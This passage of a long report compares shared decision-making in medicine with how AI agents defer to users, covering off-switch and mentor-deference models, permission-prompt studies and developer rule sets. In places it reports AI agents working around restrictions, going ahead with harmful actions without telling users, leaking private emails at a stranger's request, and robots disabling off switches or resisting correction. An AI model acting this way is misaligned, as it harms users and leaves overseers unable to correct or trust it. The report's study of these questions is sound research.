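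| Estimate | Change in people choosing surgery | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Cochrane, 2011 | 20% fewer | 36% fewer to no change |
| Cochrane, 2014 | 21% fewer | 32% fewer to 7% fewer |
| Cochrane, 2017 | 14% fewer | 25% fewer to no change |
| Cheng and colleagues, 2023 | 3% fewer | 10% fewer to 4% more |

The 2017 result was statistically significant only when the reviewers left out a study of preventive mastectomy. According to Henrard, the 2024 edition still finds that people with decision aids choose less major elective surgery and more conservative treatment.

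Cheng and colleagues covered a wider range of decisions, including caesareans and breast cancer treatment, where the alternative to one operation may be another. They also found that the effect depended on the type of surgery. So aids probably reduce some operations, but a hospital can't count on them to cut surgery by a fifth.

Decision aids should not be judged by their effect on the number of operations, since an aid can help some patients decide against surgery and others in favour without changing the total.

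### Why clinics seldom use them

Despite the trials, clinics have been slow to adopt decision aids. In a trial, researchers pick the aid, show the doctor how to use it and make sure the patient gets it. In an ordinary clinic, the doctor may have to find an aid herself, leave the patient's electronic record to open it, type in his details and then write up the discussion. All of this has to fit into a consultation that lasts about 13 minutes for the average GP in Ubbink and colleagues' review.

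Morse, Reale and colleagues (2025), in *Clinician Needs and Requirements for a Decision Aid Navigator*, interviewed 13 American clinicians about software that would find the right decision aid and open it inside the patient's record. All wanted this, but one warned that companies always promise such tools will fit smoothly into a doctor's work and they never do. Some thought aids merely repeated what they already told patients. Others wouldn't use an aid until they knew the research behind it or an organisation they trusted had approved it. One admitted sometimes learning new facts from the aids.

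These clinicians were probably easier to persuade than most. All had used decision aids before, and 10 of the 13 spent at least half their time on medical computing. Morse and colleagues also cite earlier findings that clinics lack money to train staff and that many aids are out of date.

Henrard reports that most of the decision aids in the Cochrane trials are not available in Belgium, and that more than half of guidelines on bowel cancer screening don't mention shared decision-making. In *Benefits of using decision aids highlighted in updated Cochrane review*, Jenkins mentions building aids into guidelines as one way to get doctors to use them.

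Doctors who do use an aid may use only part of it. In Dutch hospitals, Noordman and colleagues studied picture-based aids designed with people who have trouble reading medical information. Most clinicians mainly showed the overview of treatments and spent less time on the pages about each treatment's risks and results. Most didn't know that the aids came with a user guide. The average OPTION score was 46, far above the usual score for GPs, but the researchers had recorded only consultations in which the clinician used an aid. Kidney specialists scored higher than clinicians treating arthritis, and their consultations averaged 42 minutes, compared with 12 for the arthritis clinicians.

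Medicare, the American public insurer, tries to overcome such reluctance by paying for certain procedures, such as implanting a defibrillator, only if doctor and patient have shared the decision. This gives hospitals a reason to hold the conversation, or at least to record that they held it. Like a signed consent form, the record doesn't show how much the patient understood or whether his answers affected the decision.

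### Language models that explain and ask

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could make some of this easier. They can rewrite a consent form in plain language, and a patient can ask them questions at home for as long as he likes.

So far, researchers have mostly tested whether language models produce good documents. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* (Koliou, Kourtidis et al., 2026) describes a study in which ChatGPT explained six operations more completely and accurately than surgeons' own paperwork did. In another, GPT-4 rewrote consent forms from 15 American hospitals, lowering their reading level from that of a university student to that of a 14-year-old. But when a model shortened the sentences in Korean forms for liver surgery, reviewers thought its descriptions of the risks were worse.

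None of the studies of consent documents showed that patients understood more or made better decisions. Some of the studies used models that are now several generations old, and newer models may well write better forms. But an easier form doesn't always inform people better, as Emanuel and colleagues found with their shortest version. The evidence for older kinds of software is stronger. Koliou and colleagues cite a review in which 11 of 13 interactive programs improved patients' understanding. So did all three methods in which staff tested patients on what they had heard or asked them to explain it back.

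Patients may also care who is talking to them. In a British experiment that Koliou and colleagues describe, people read an imaginary consent conversation. When they thought an AI system had conducted it, 87.6% judged the consent valid but only 59.5% were satisfied. More than 93% were satisfied when they thought the same words came from a doctor.

A more ambitious idea is to let a model help patients work out what they want. Allen, Levy and Wilkinson (2025), in *Empowering Patient Autonomy*, point out that patients often agree to surgery after one talk with a doctor, though nobody buys a house after one talk with the estate agent. They propose four stages. First, the doctor discusses the patient's goals with him. The patient then talks to the model at home, asking whatever he likes, including questions he might think too trivial for a doctor. The model writes a report on his concerns and on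 anything he seems to have misunderstood. Finally, the doctor reads the report, talks to the patient again and asks for his consent.

This could help a man who knows that he values his independence but not which prostate treatment fits that value. The model could prompt him to consider whether he would rather risk a second operation or a longer recovery, and prompt him again a few days later. His urologist would then begin their second conversation with a much better idea of what he cares about.

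Allen and colleagues present an argument rather than trial results, and their proposal, too, faces the problem that patients may form their preferences during the conversation. A model that talks to a frightened patient for hours could shape what he wants more than a hurried doctor could, even if it never recommends anything. The model earns no fee for surgery, but the hospital that sets it up may. Koliou and colleagues add that an AI system should not infer a patient's values from his age or background, and that a clinician must still judge whether he is able to decide and is choosing freely.

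### Options and recommendations

Even with decision aids and training, the doctor still decides which treatments to offer and says which one she would choose, and both strongly influence the final choice.

A published decision aid can weaken a doctor's control over which options a patient hears about. A man with an enlarged prostate who reads the NHS leaflet will learn about Urolift even if his urologist has reasonably ruled it out and never mentions it. He can then ask why, or look for another surgeon, but he can't make his urologist provide it. Whoever wrote the leaflet also had to decide which options to include.

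A doctor's recommendation is harder to counter. In Scherr and colleagues' study, the veterans with early prostate cancer had all received a decision aid, yet most still had the treatment their urologist recommended.

A language model could make the recommendation instead, but the same problem would arise. If it ranks HoLEP above Urolift because HoLEP relieves symptoms more often, the ranking presupposes that relief matters more to the man than ejaculation. Koliou and colleagues therefore want the strictest safeguards for systems that rank treatments. Allen and colleagues propose that the doctor have the first and last conversations with the patient, with the model's conversation in between. That conversation might show that he would accept weaker relief to protect his sex life, but he will get Urolift only if his urologist is willing to offer it.

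## Should AI agents defer to people as professionals defer to clients?

When a language model recommends a prostate operation, the patient and his urologist still make the decision. An AI agent may send emails, move money or rewrite code itself, so its designers have to decide when it should stop and ask. Researchers have been building mathematical models of that choice for about a decade. In these models, deference depends mostly on what the agent and the person each know, which makes it easier to see how much of the medical argument applies to AI agents.

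### When an agent should let a person stop it

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that could do something for a person but isn't sure she would like it. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, she can let it go ahead or switch it off. The robot's only aim is to get her what she wants, and switching off has a value of 0.

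Suppose a person always knows whether a robot's action would be good for her, and stops the robot only if it would be bad. The robot then loses nothing by waiting for her decision, even when it is almost certain she will approve, and it gains something whenever the action could be either good or bad for her. So it has a reason to leave its off switch working even if no one orders it to.

This result requires a robot that is somewhat uncertain about what the person wants, and a person with decent judgement. A robot that is certain will defer only to someone who never makes a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. If a person presses the switch at random, the robot can't learn from her choice whether its action was good. A robot that is less certain than the evidence warrants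 will defer more but achieve less, so designers can't fix everything by making robots more uncertain.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) describes other ways the argument can fail. A robot that could learn what the person wants from another source might disable its switch, consult that source, and then decide for itself. Carey, a critic of the model, pointed out that a robot with wrong assumptions about someone's values or rationality may resist correction even though its designers built it to accept it.

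### What asking is worth

To see how good a person's judgement has to be, suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. An agent that acts alone gets 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average.

Now suppose it asks someone who gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. She allows a good action with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*, so the average is:

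6(1 − *e*) − 4*e* = 6 − 10*e*

| Whom the agent asks | Average result |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 2 |
| Someone who is never wrong | 6 |
| Someone who is wrong 20% of the time | 4 |
| Someone who is wrong 40% of the time | 2 |
| Someone who is wrong 50% of the time | 1 |
| Someone who always follows the agent's recommendation | 2 |

Asking helps only if *e* is below 0.4, the agent's error rate when it acts alone. The person in the last row adds nothing, because the agent recommends acting and she agrees. If her time is worth anything, asking her is a waste. But she doesn't have to be very attentive to be useful. If she allowed every good action and stopped only a quarter of the bad ones, the average would rise to 3.

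As agents improve, people have to be more accurate to be worth asking. If an agent is right 95% of the time, asking a person helps only if she is wrong less than 5% of the time. When mistakes do much more harm, less accurate people are worth asking too. If a bad outcome is worth −100 instead of −10, the same agent can expect 4.5 by acting alone and 9.5 − 14.5*e* by asking, where *e* is the person's error rate, so even someone who is wrong a third of the time is worth asking. This gives agents a good reason to ask before deleting a database, but not before renaming a file.

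### Obeying a person who makes mistakes

In the off-switch game, the person can only allow an action or stop it. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), she gives orders, which the robot can follow or disobey. She knows what she values but sometimes gives an order that doesn't serve it. A robot that always obeys can serve her values no better than her orders do. A robot that infers her values from her past orders can do better by occasionally disobeying, and it eventually gains most from disobeying the people who make the most mistakes. This is close to Conly's case for paternalism, since the robot corrects people's means but keeps their ends.

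The proof assumes that the robot has considered everything the person might care about. In simulations, robots that left out some relevant considerations disobeyed too often, and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots that included irrelevant considerations obeyed more than they needed to but still did well. A urologist who thought only about symptoms and survival would make the first mistake, and would conclude that a man who refused surgery to protect his sex life was confused.

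Milli and colleagues suggest that a robot obey for a trial period and check how often its orders look irrational under its own model of what the person wants. If many do, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. Doctors could use the same test. If most of a surgeon's patients seem unreasonable to her, she should suspect that she has misunderstood them.

### When each side knows something different

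In these two models, the person has all the relevant knowledge, unlike a doctor's patient or a manager whose agent has read far more of the company's code than he has. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) model an agent and a person who have different information.

In one of their examples, a woman wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs the old or the new operating system, and only the agent knows which one its code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

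| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| She has the old system | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| She has the new system | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the agent always asks, she does best to say yes only when she has the new system, and the average result is 1. The best plan is for the agent to run old code without asking and to ask only about new code, which raises the average to 1.75. Part of the gain comes from her knowing that the agent asks only about new code, which lets her give the right answer every time.

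Garber and colleagues prove that an AI agent can always defer to a person who knows everything the agent knows, and never needs to defer if the agent knows everything the person knows. If either can tell the other everything they know, the listener can decide alone. Gafni and colleagues described the same two arrangements for doctors and patients.

But these proofs justify deference only as a way to get the best result. In these models, an agent that knew everything about a man's preferences would have no reason to consult him, whereas a surgeon who knew them equally well would still need his permission to operate. The models leave out the argument that the choice belongs to the principal.

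Asking can also fail because the person doesn't take the question seriously. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot deciding whether to grab an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed and the stack will probably fall, for an average loss of 840. The floor supervisor can't see this. She thinks there is a 30% chance of such a hazard and a 70% chance that the grab is safe and worth 430. On those odds the grab is worth 49 on average, so she would approve it. The robot predicts this, and asking carries a penalty of 100, so it grabs the item without asking and the stack falls.

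The failure occurs partly because the model only lets the robot act or ask. A real robot could refuse, or report the broken bracket. Tong's solution is still useful. If the supervisor knows that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she will take its question as a warning and stop the grab. She would get no such warning from an agent that asked about everything.

### Handing the decision to a mentor

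Under mentor deference, an agent that is unsure hands the decision to a human, called the mentor. The best-known version is in Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). Their agent keeps many theories about how the world works and updates their probabilities as it learns. It considers only the most probable theories, enough to cover, say, 95% of its belief. It judges each plan by how well it would do under the least favourable of these theories, and chooses the plan that does best. The mentor chooses the next action instead if the agent estimates that the mentor would do much better, or if every plan might end in zero reward.

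Cohen and Hutter prove that this agent eventually does at least about as well as its mentor while asking the mentor for help less and less often. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will very probably never be the first to cause a given kind of event, provided a computer could recognise that kind of event within certain limits. So if the mentor would never cause a particular catastrophe, the agent probably won't either. Designers don't have to define the catastrophe in advance, because the agent treats anything new as possibly ruinous.

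This is less like informed consent than it sounds, because a patient only has to say yes or no, while the mentor chooses the action. A surgeon who followed this design would have her patient perform the operation. The promise to do about as well as the mentor is therefore worth little when the mentor can't do the job. But the mentor only needs to avoid causing a disaster himself, which he may be able to do by stopping. He doesn't need to spot the danger in someone else's plan, which is often the hardest thing for a layperson. Some later work, such as *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), allows for mentors who are not the best at the task.

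*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) offers a simpler design. The agent's real rewards run from 0 to 1, but it believes that a huge loss, −*L*, is also possible. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain and a lot to lose from trying anything new. It hands over to a mentor whenever its expected score falls to −1. If *L* is 99, a 2% chance of permanent disaster is enough, even if everything would otherwise go perfectly, because 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 99 = −1. The agent also lets a mentor take over at random moments, less and less often, to learn from what the mentor does.

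Nobody can run either design exactly as described, because the calculations are too large or impossible. Ebtekar and Cohen add that their agent can't tell good novelty from bad, so it may never achieve anything its mentors couldn't. It might also build a successor without the same restraints, and the mentors might be unable to stop it.

All these designs rely on the agent having doubts at the right moment. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) trained an agent on a video game in which the coin always lay at the far right, then moved the coin to the middle. The agent could ask an expert for its next move when it was unsure. Asking improved its results, but it mostly asked after it had run past the coin and hit the wall. It rarely asked when it reached the coin, even though the coin's position was what had changed. Susan's surgeon similarly had no doubts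 about the mastectomy that might have led her to ask.

### Why the comparison with doctors fits

AI agents face the same division between facts and values as doctors. An agent may be better than its user at predicting which flight will be late, but not at judging whether he would rather risk missing a meeting or get up at four for an earlier flight.

Medical AI has already raised this problem. IBM's Watson for Oncology ranked cancer treatments by how long patients were likely to live free of disease. A patient who cared more about comfort got a list in the wrong order, and nothing on it showed that someone else had chosen the order. McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, warned that fixed, hidden value judgements like this could bring back paternalism, and called for systems that adjust to each patient's priorities. The veterans with prostate cancer mostly had whatever treatment their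 urologist recommended, so even a ranking that only advises doctor and patient can matter a great deal.

Knowing which outcome a system is designed to favour isn't enough to correct for that bias. *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* describes a cancer patient, Alice, who wants to live long enough to see her granddaughter born. A system designed to extend life might still recommend palliative care for her, perhaps because it predicts that chemotherapy wouldn't keep her alive until the birth. Her doctor needs to know the reasons for the recommendation to tell whether it suits her.

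The law on patients who can't decide alone offers designers of AI agents two models. A substitute decision-maker chooses for the patient, and must follow his known wishes and values where possible. Under supported decision-making, the patient makes the choice himself, with help understanding the options. Kerr and Gruben, in *AIs as Substitute Decision-Makers* (2019), observe that the law is moving towards support for patients while doctors are starting to let machines substitute for their own judgement. An agent that acts on its prediction of what the user would say is a substitute decision-maker, even if the prediction is accurate.

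Designers have more choice about how an AI agent talks to people than medical schools have about how doctors do. *Which AI doctor would you like to see?* (2025) had GPT-4 imitate several models of how doctors talk to patients. A company can change how its model speaks to everyone in a day, while a hospital can't easily change how all its surgeons speak. The company can also give the model the same case a thousand times with different priorities to see whether the advice changes, which would be impractical with a surgeon.

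### Where the comparison breaks down

A patient who agrees to surgery without understanding it has other protections. His surgeon trained for years, holds a licence she could lose, and works beside colleagues who would notice if she operated on the wrong people. She also has a body and knows roughly what pain and embarrassment are like. Because so much else limits what a surgeon will do, fairly weak consent can do little harm. When a user approves an AI agent's action without understanding it, his approval may be the only check on that action.

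Medical AI usually keeps a professional involved. In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) imagine a system that recommends a full dose of blood thinners for a 75-year-old with a small clot in the lung. The doctor would rather wait and watch, partly because the patient has bled before and fears bleeding again. Pozzi and colleagues argue that whether the doctor should defer to the system, overrule it or ask a colleague depends on what exactly the doctor and the system disagree about. That seems right, but it takes a doctor to identify the disagreement. A layperson whose agent proposes a change to his company's payment software may have nobody to ask except another copy of the same model, which would probably make the same mistake.

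Agents also differ from professionals in how many decisions they make. A surgeon asks permission once for an operation that lasts hours, while an agent may take a thousand actions in that time. Reviewing each one for 30 seconds would take its user more than eight hours. The user has to approve categories of action in advance or let the agent decide which actions to raise, as a lawyer decides which tactics to discuss with her client. *The Oversight Game* (2025) treats human attention as scarce and considers when to use it, instead of trying to infer what the person wants.

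An agent's actions also affect people who never agreed to anything. A patient mostly risks his own body, while a user who tells an agent to make 10,000 marketing calls risks disturbing other people. If consent is a waiver, as Manson and O'Neill hold, the user can't waive the agent's obligations to the people it calls. Lawyers have the same problem on a smaller scale, and their professional rules forbid lying to a court, even if a client asks them to.

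It may also be hard to tell whether a model is steering people. Allen and colleagues consider comparing patients who talk to a language model before surgery with patients who don't. If the first group chose differently, the model might have steered them or helped them understand the options. Trials of decision aids face the same difficulty, but an aid gives every reader the same text, which anyone can check, while a model has a different conversation with each patient.

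These differences are mostly reasons not to rely on a user's permission to make an action safe, but they don't make it wrong to ask what he wants. The weaker the other protections are, the more useful it is for someone to be able to say no.

### Making loyalty a legal duty

Sceptics about consent would put duties on the expert, and legal scholars have proposed the same for technology companies. In 2015 Jack Balkin argued that companies holding people's personal data should owe those people duties like a financial adviser's. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog later argued for a duty of loyalty, partly because hardly anyone reads privacy notices. Lina Khan and David Pozen were among the critics. A platform such as a social network serves millions of users with conflicting interests, and rarely acts for any one of them the way a lawyer acts for a client.

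AI agents do act for particular people, so the law of agency fits them better. It covers anyone who acts on another's behalf, such as an estate agent, and requires them to be loyal, careful and obedient and to disclose what the client needs to know. Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, nevertheless think treating software this way would be a mistake.

Cheong and colleagues first object that the law expects one principal and one agent, but an AI agent's behaviour depends on the company that trained the model, the company that runs it, the developer who built a product on it and the user, who can't see most of what the others did. As a result, the agent is less loyal to the user. They cite tests of 23 language models, most of which recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. In another study they cite, agents with nothing to gain disclosed 124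 emails containing private details such as bank accounts because someone other than their owner said the request was urgent.

They also argue that penalties can't deter software, which has no money, reputation or freedom to lose. It may be hard to sue anyone else, because many companies shaped what the agent did and few left clear evidence of their part in it.

These are strong reasons not to make the software a fiduciary, but weaker ones against putting the duty on a company. A company can pay damages, and if its agent secretly favours sponsors, a court could hold the company responsible without deciding whether the agent was disloyal. Cheong and colleagues themselves recommend dividing legal liability among the companies involved, keeping technical records that show who did what, and disclosing an agent's risks and limits more clearly. Experience with consent forms suggests that disclosure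 will help users least, though it may make companies more careful. Even if a duty of loyalty were perfectly enforced, the agent would still have to find out what its user wanted, as financial advisers do.

### What developers ask of their models

Developers have written their own rules in the meantime, and these differ in which professional they resemble.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company has revised several times since 2024, puts OpenAI's own rules first, then the instructions of the developer who built the product, then the user's. Within those limits, the model should pursue the user's goals and not its own. It should point out instructions that look like mistakes but respect the user's decision. For longer tasks, it should stay within a scope that the user has agreed to. This is closest to the lawyer's arrangement, and the agreed scope determines which means need the client's approval.

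Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on judgement. Claude should consider a person's deeper aims and long-term wellbeing as well as his literal request, while respecting his right to decide his own affairs. If a programmer wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can object but should then fix it as asked. This resembles shared decision-making, especially the interpretive doctor. The constitution also includes some fiduciary duty, since a business that builds on Claude may restrict what it does for users but may not turn it against them. But Claude's loyalty is divided, because it answers to Anthropic and the business as well as the user. Claude may refuse to take part in something it thinks is wrong, but it must not lie to the people responsible for overseeing it or sabotage their efforts.

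Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which THE Journal reported on in September 2026, puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around a rule. Microsoft had not yet trained models on the draft and planned to start using a revised version in 2027. The draft is closest to informed consent, particularly the patient's right to refuse, because it protects a person's power to say no whether or not they understand what they are stopping.

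None of the three companies has adopted the paternalist view, although all of them want models to refuse some harmful requests. Those refusals mostly protect other people, like a doctor's refusal to prescribe antibiotics for a cold. Cases are harder when the model doesn't notice that a choice depends on the user's values. An agent may delete a programmer's old log files as routine cleanup, and the programmer can't object if he never learns that it considered keeping them.

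## What happens when people approve, direct and take advice from AI systems

Users seldom refuse when an AI agent asks permission to act. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that people approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Each prompt shows an action the agent proposes, such as running a command, and waits for the user to approve or refuse it.

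Most commands are harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers take part in a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

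Anthropic had an interest in showing how badly people do, because it published these results to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had little to lose, since the code wasn't theirs. But that was true throughout each session, so the decline probably reflects habit or fatigue. By the earlier worked example, a reviewer who stops one bad action in seven and allows every good one is still slightly better than no reviewer.

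Many users admit that they don't read permission requests closely. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners how they handle these requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skim and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. In a separate interview, one practitioner complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

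Careful reading may not help much either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that weak review by users contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31 the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. Patients who sign consent forms they don't understand are in a similar position, but they can usually ask the surgeon to explain, and they don't have to sign hundreds of forms a day.

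Experienced users are more likely to let an AI agent act without approving each step. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an Anthropic study found that new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% after some 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching for problems, which is sensible if they can undo a mistake, but not if the agent has deleted the only copy of something.

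### Setting rules in advance

A user who is tired of prompts could instead tell the agent beforehand what it may do. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this on 113 Americans who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails and travel. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

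One group approved or refused every action. A second group approved or refused only the actions that an automated check didn't let through. People in the third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approved each action | Automated check first | Own rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
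| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Approved an unrequested action when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Share of unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

The people who set their own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later, and they usually said yes when asked. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel they had already been careful. All three groups reported feeling highly in control, much as the Dutch viewers felt free to choose after a doctor's remark had influenced them.

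The two-thirds approval rate slightly exaggerates the problem, because people who had chosen "never" for private information didn't get prompts about it. Yan also added some people to the third group without random assignment. And people may be glad the assistant suggested something they hadn't requested, such as $12 of travel insurance. That makes it harder to explain why, when the assistant asked 23 people in the third group to let it read their private messages, 17 agreed.

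### Mistakes that nobody notices

A user can also check an agent's work after the agent has finished. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory study in which 36 people were given short programming tasks and an agent to write the code. In some tasks, the code passed the basic checks but broke one of the less obvious requirements. The participants knew that the checks didn't cover everything, but they fixed only 28 of 71 such faults. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

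Readers of Emanuel's long consent form also thought they understood more than they did. The programming study was small, but it is good evidence of overconfidence because the researchers planted the faults and so knew who had missed them. People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better guide than their confidence, averaging 4.1 when they caught the fault and 3.5 when they didn't. Asking people what they checked is therefore probably more useful than asking whether they are sure.

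Advanced programmers also caught more of the faults than beginners (57% versus 17%), although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Frequent use of agents made no difference.

Seeing the agent fail made people more alert, but not for long. They caught 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These samples are too small to estimate how fast the effect fades. Susan's surgeon had no earlier visible failure as a warning.

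People can supervise well when they are suspicious. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied websites designed to trick visitors, for example with hidden terms. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the tricks when they supervised an agent, largely because they stopped it when it did something unexpected. However, they paid less attention to the rest of the page, and they disliked it when the agent chose between reasonable options without asking them.

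All this assumes that the agent tells its user what they need to know. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents on tasks where one page contained a fact showing that the requested action would hurt someone. In three settings, DeepSeek's model received that page in every run before it had to decide, yet 39–87% of the runs ended with the harmful action. Agents that went ahead hardly ever told the user about the harm. These were test scenarios, so they don't show how often real users meet the problem. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had worked around restrictions instead of stopping, and users can't consent to an action if the agent doesn't ask them first.

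### Choosing the goal and leaving the rest

Users of coding agents seem to divide decisions with them as clients do with lawyers, though nobody told them to. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it, such as which files to change.

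Users also take more interest in plans than in single commands. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of its permission prompts. Plans may be wrong more often, or users may reject them just to ask for a small change. But a plan is written in terms of what users want, so they can judge it without knowing what each command does. Robert McCoy likewise knew at once that he objected to his lawyer's plan.

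Users got more out of the agent when they knew the subject well, whether or not they were programmers. An expert's instruction led to about 12 actions on average, and a beginner's led to about five. Beginners' sessions reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users at intermediate level or above. For example, an accountant who knows which rules a script must enforce can let the agent write the code, because she will notice if the totals are wrong.

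The sample is very large, but a language model judged who made each decision in the sessions. The data also don't show which decisions mattered to the user. Deleting old log files, for example, might matter to him. Automated checks can't identify these decisions either. Anthropic's check looks for commands that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems, so it would probably not stop an agent from choosing the cheaper of two flights for a user who cares more about sleep than price.

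### Letting a chatbot decide

People also bring personal decisions to chatbots, and some leave the whole decision to the chatbot. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person disempowered if his beliefs about reality are inaccurate, his value judgements aren't really his own, or his actions don't fit his values. Since a conversation rarely reveals what someone values, they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment.

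| Kind of distortion | Severe example | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The chatbot confirms a delusion | 0.076% of conversations | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only the chatbot's moral views | 0.01–0.08% | None found |
| Actions | The user leaves many decisions to the chatbot | 0.01–0.08% | 0.018% |

The last column also counts moderate cases. Severe cases are rare, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 involving severe distortion of reality. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those about health, compared with under 1% of those about software. It also seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users had rated, though the researchers don't know why.

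In some conversations, users asked a chatbot what to say to a partner, sent its words almost unchanged and came back for the next message. Some later regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me". A person who sends a chatbot's break-up message has delegated something that depends almost entirely on their own feelings, unlike a patient who asks a doctor to solve a technical problem such as choosing a blood pressure drug.

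Wanting someone else to decide isn't a sign that something has gone wrong, as Carl Schneider's exhausted patients showed and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge. They say even an ordinary visit to a doctor can disempower the patient to some degree, because the doctor controls both the treatment and much of what the patient knows about it. Unlike an AI system, though, a doctor has professional duties and usually meets the patient in person.

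The measurements are rough. Another Claude model rated the conversations on a four-level scale, and its ratings were within one level of a human's over 95% of the time, which is a loose standard on so short a scale. Actual harm is probably more common than the conversations show, because a user who regrets taking a chatbot's advice has no particular reason to go back and say so.

### Whether models hand decisions back

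A chatbot could respond to such requests by helping the user decide for himself. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 language models on this and five related behaviours.

| Behaviour | What earns a high score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asking for crucial information the user left out | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Accepting an unusual value the user has stated | 42.1% |
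| Correct misinformation | Pointing out a false claim in the user's message | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaving a major life decision to the user | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Helping with a problem without giving the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Declining to become the user's partner or personal adviser | 33.0% |

A language model wrote the users' messages, 500 for each behaviour. Another scored each answer, starting from 10 points and deducting some for each fault. In the test of whether models defer to the user on important decisions, a user asks the model to make one, such as whether to quit a job. He says he will act on its answer and gives a reason why the model should decide, such as stress. Sturgeon and colleagues added these reasons because without them the models had consistently left the decision to the user, so the scores measure how models behave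 under pressure.

Anthropic's models scored 59.5% on this test, Google's 42.5%, Meta's 30.3%, OpenAI's 26.1% and xAI's 17.8%. Scores could differ even more between models from the same company, as with OpenAI's o3 (48.8%) and GPT-4.1 (3.5%). Models typically expressed some hesitation but still made a recommendation.

Doctors do much the same, and patients often want them to, so a model that refuses to recommend anything may be as unhelpful as a surgeon who only lists the options. It would be fairer to judge a model by whether it finds out what matters to users before advising them. The test of clarifying questions comes closer to measuring this, and the newest models did much better on it. GPT-5, Grok-4 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored between 62% and 81%, while 12 older models scored under 10%.

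The scores are best for comparing models. The users were imaginary, each conversation lasted one turn, and even the newest models in the test are more than a year old. People also disagree about what supports a user's agency. When 468 people rated some of the same answers, the scoring model's ratings agreed more closely with their average than their individual ratings agreed with each other.

### Advice that depends on the model

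A user's choice of chatbot may therefore affect his decisions, as a patient's choice of town does. Anthropic's models were the most likely to leave decisions to the user but the least likely to accept his unusual values. In the test of unusual values, imaginary users had to choose between something odd they cared about, such as palindromes, and something conventional, such as money. Anthropic's models scored 25.1% and Meta's scored 56.2%. A response that includes "it's your decision" and then gives arguments for the money resembles the consultations in which Dutch clinicians called surgery the gold standard before mentioning anything else.

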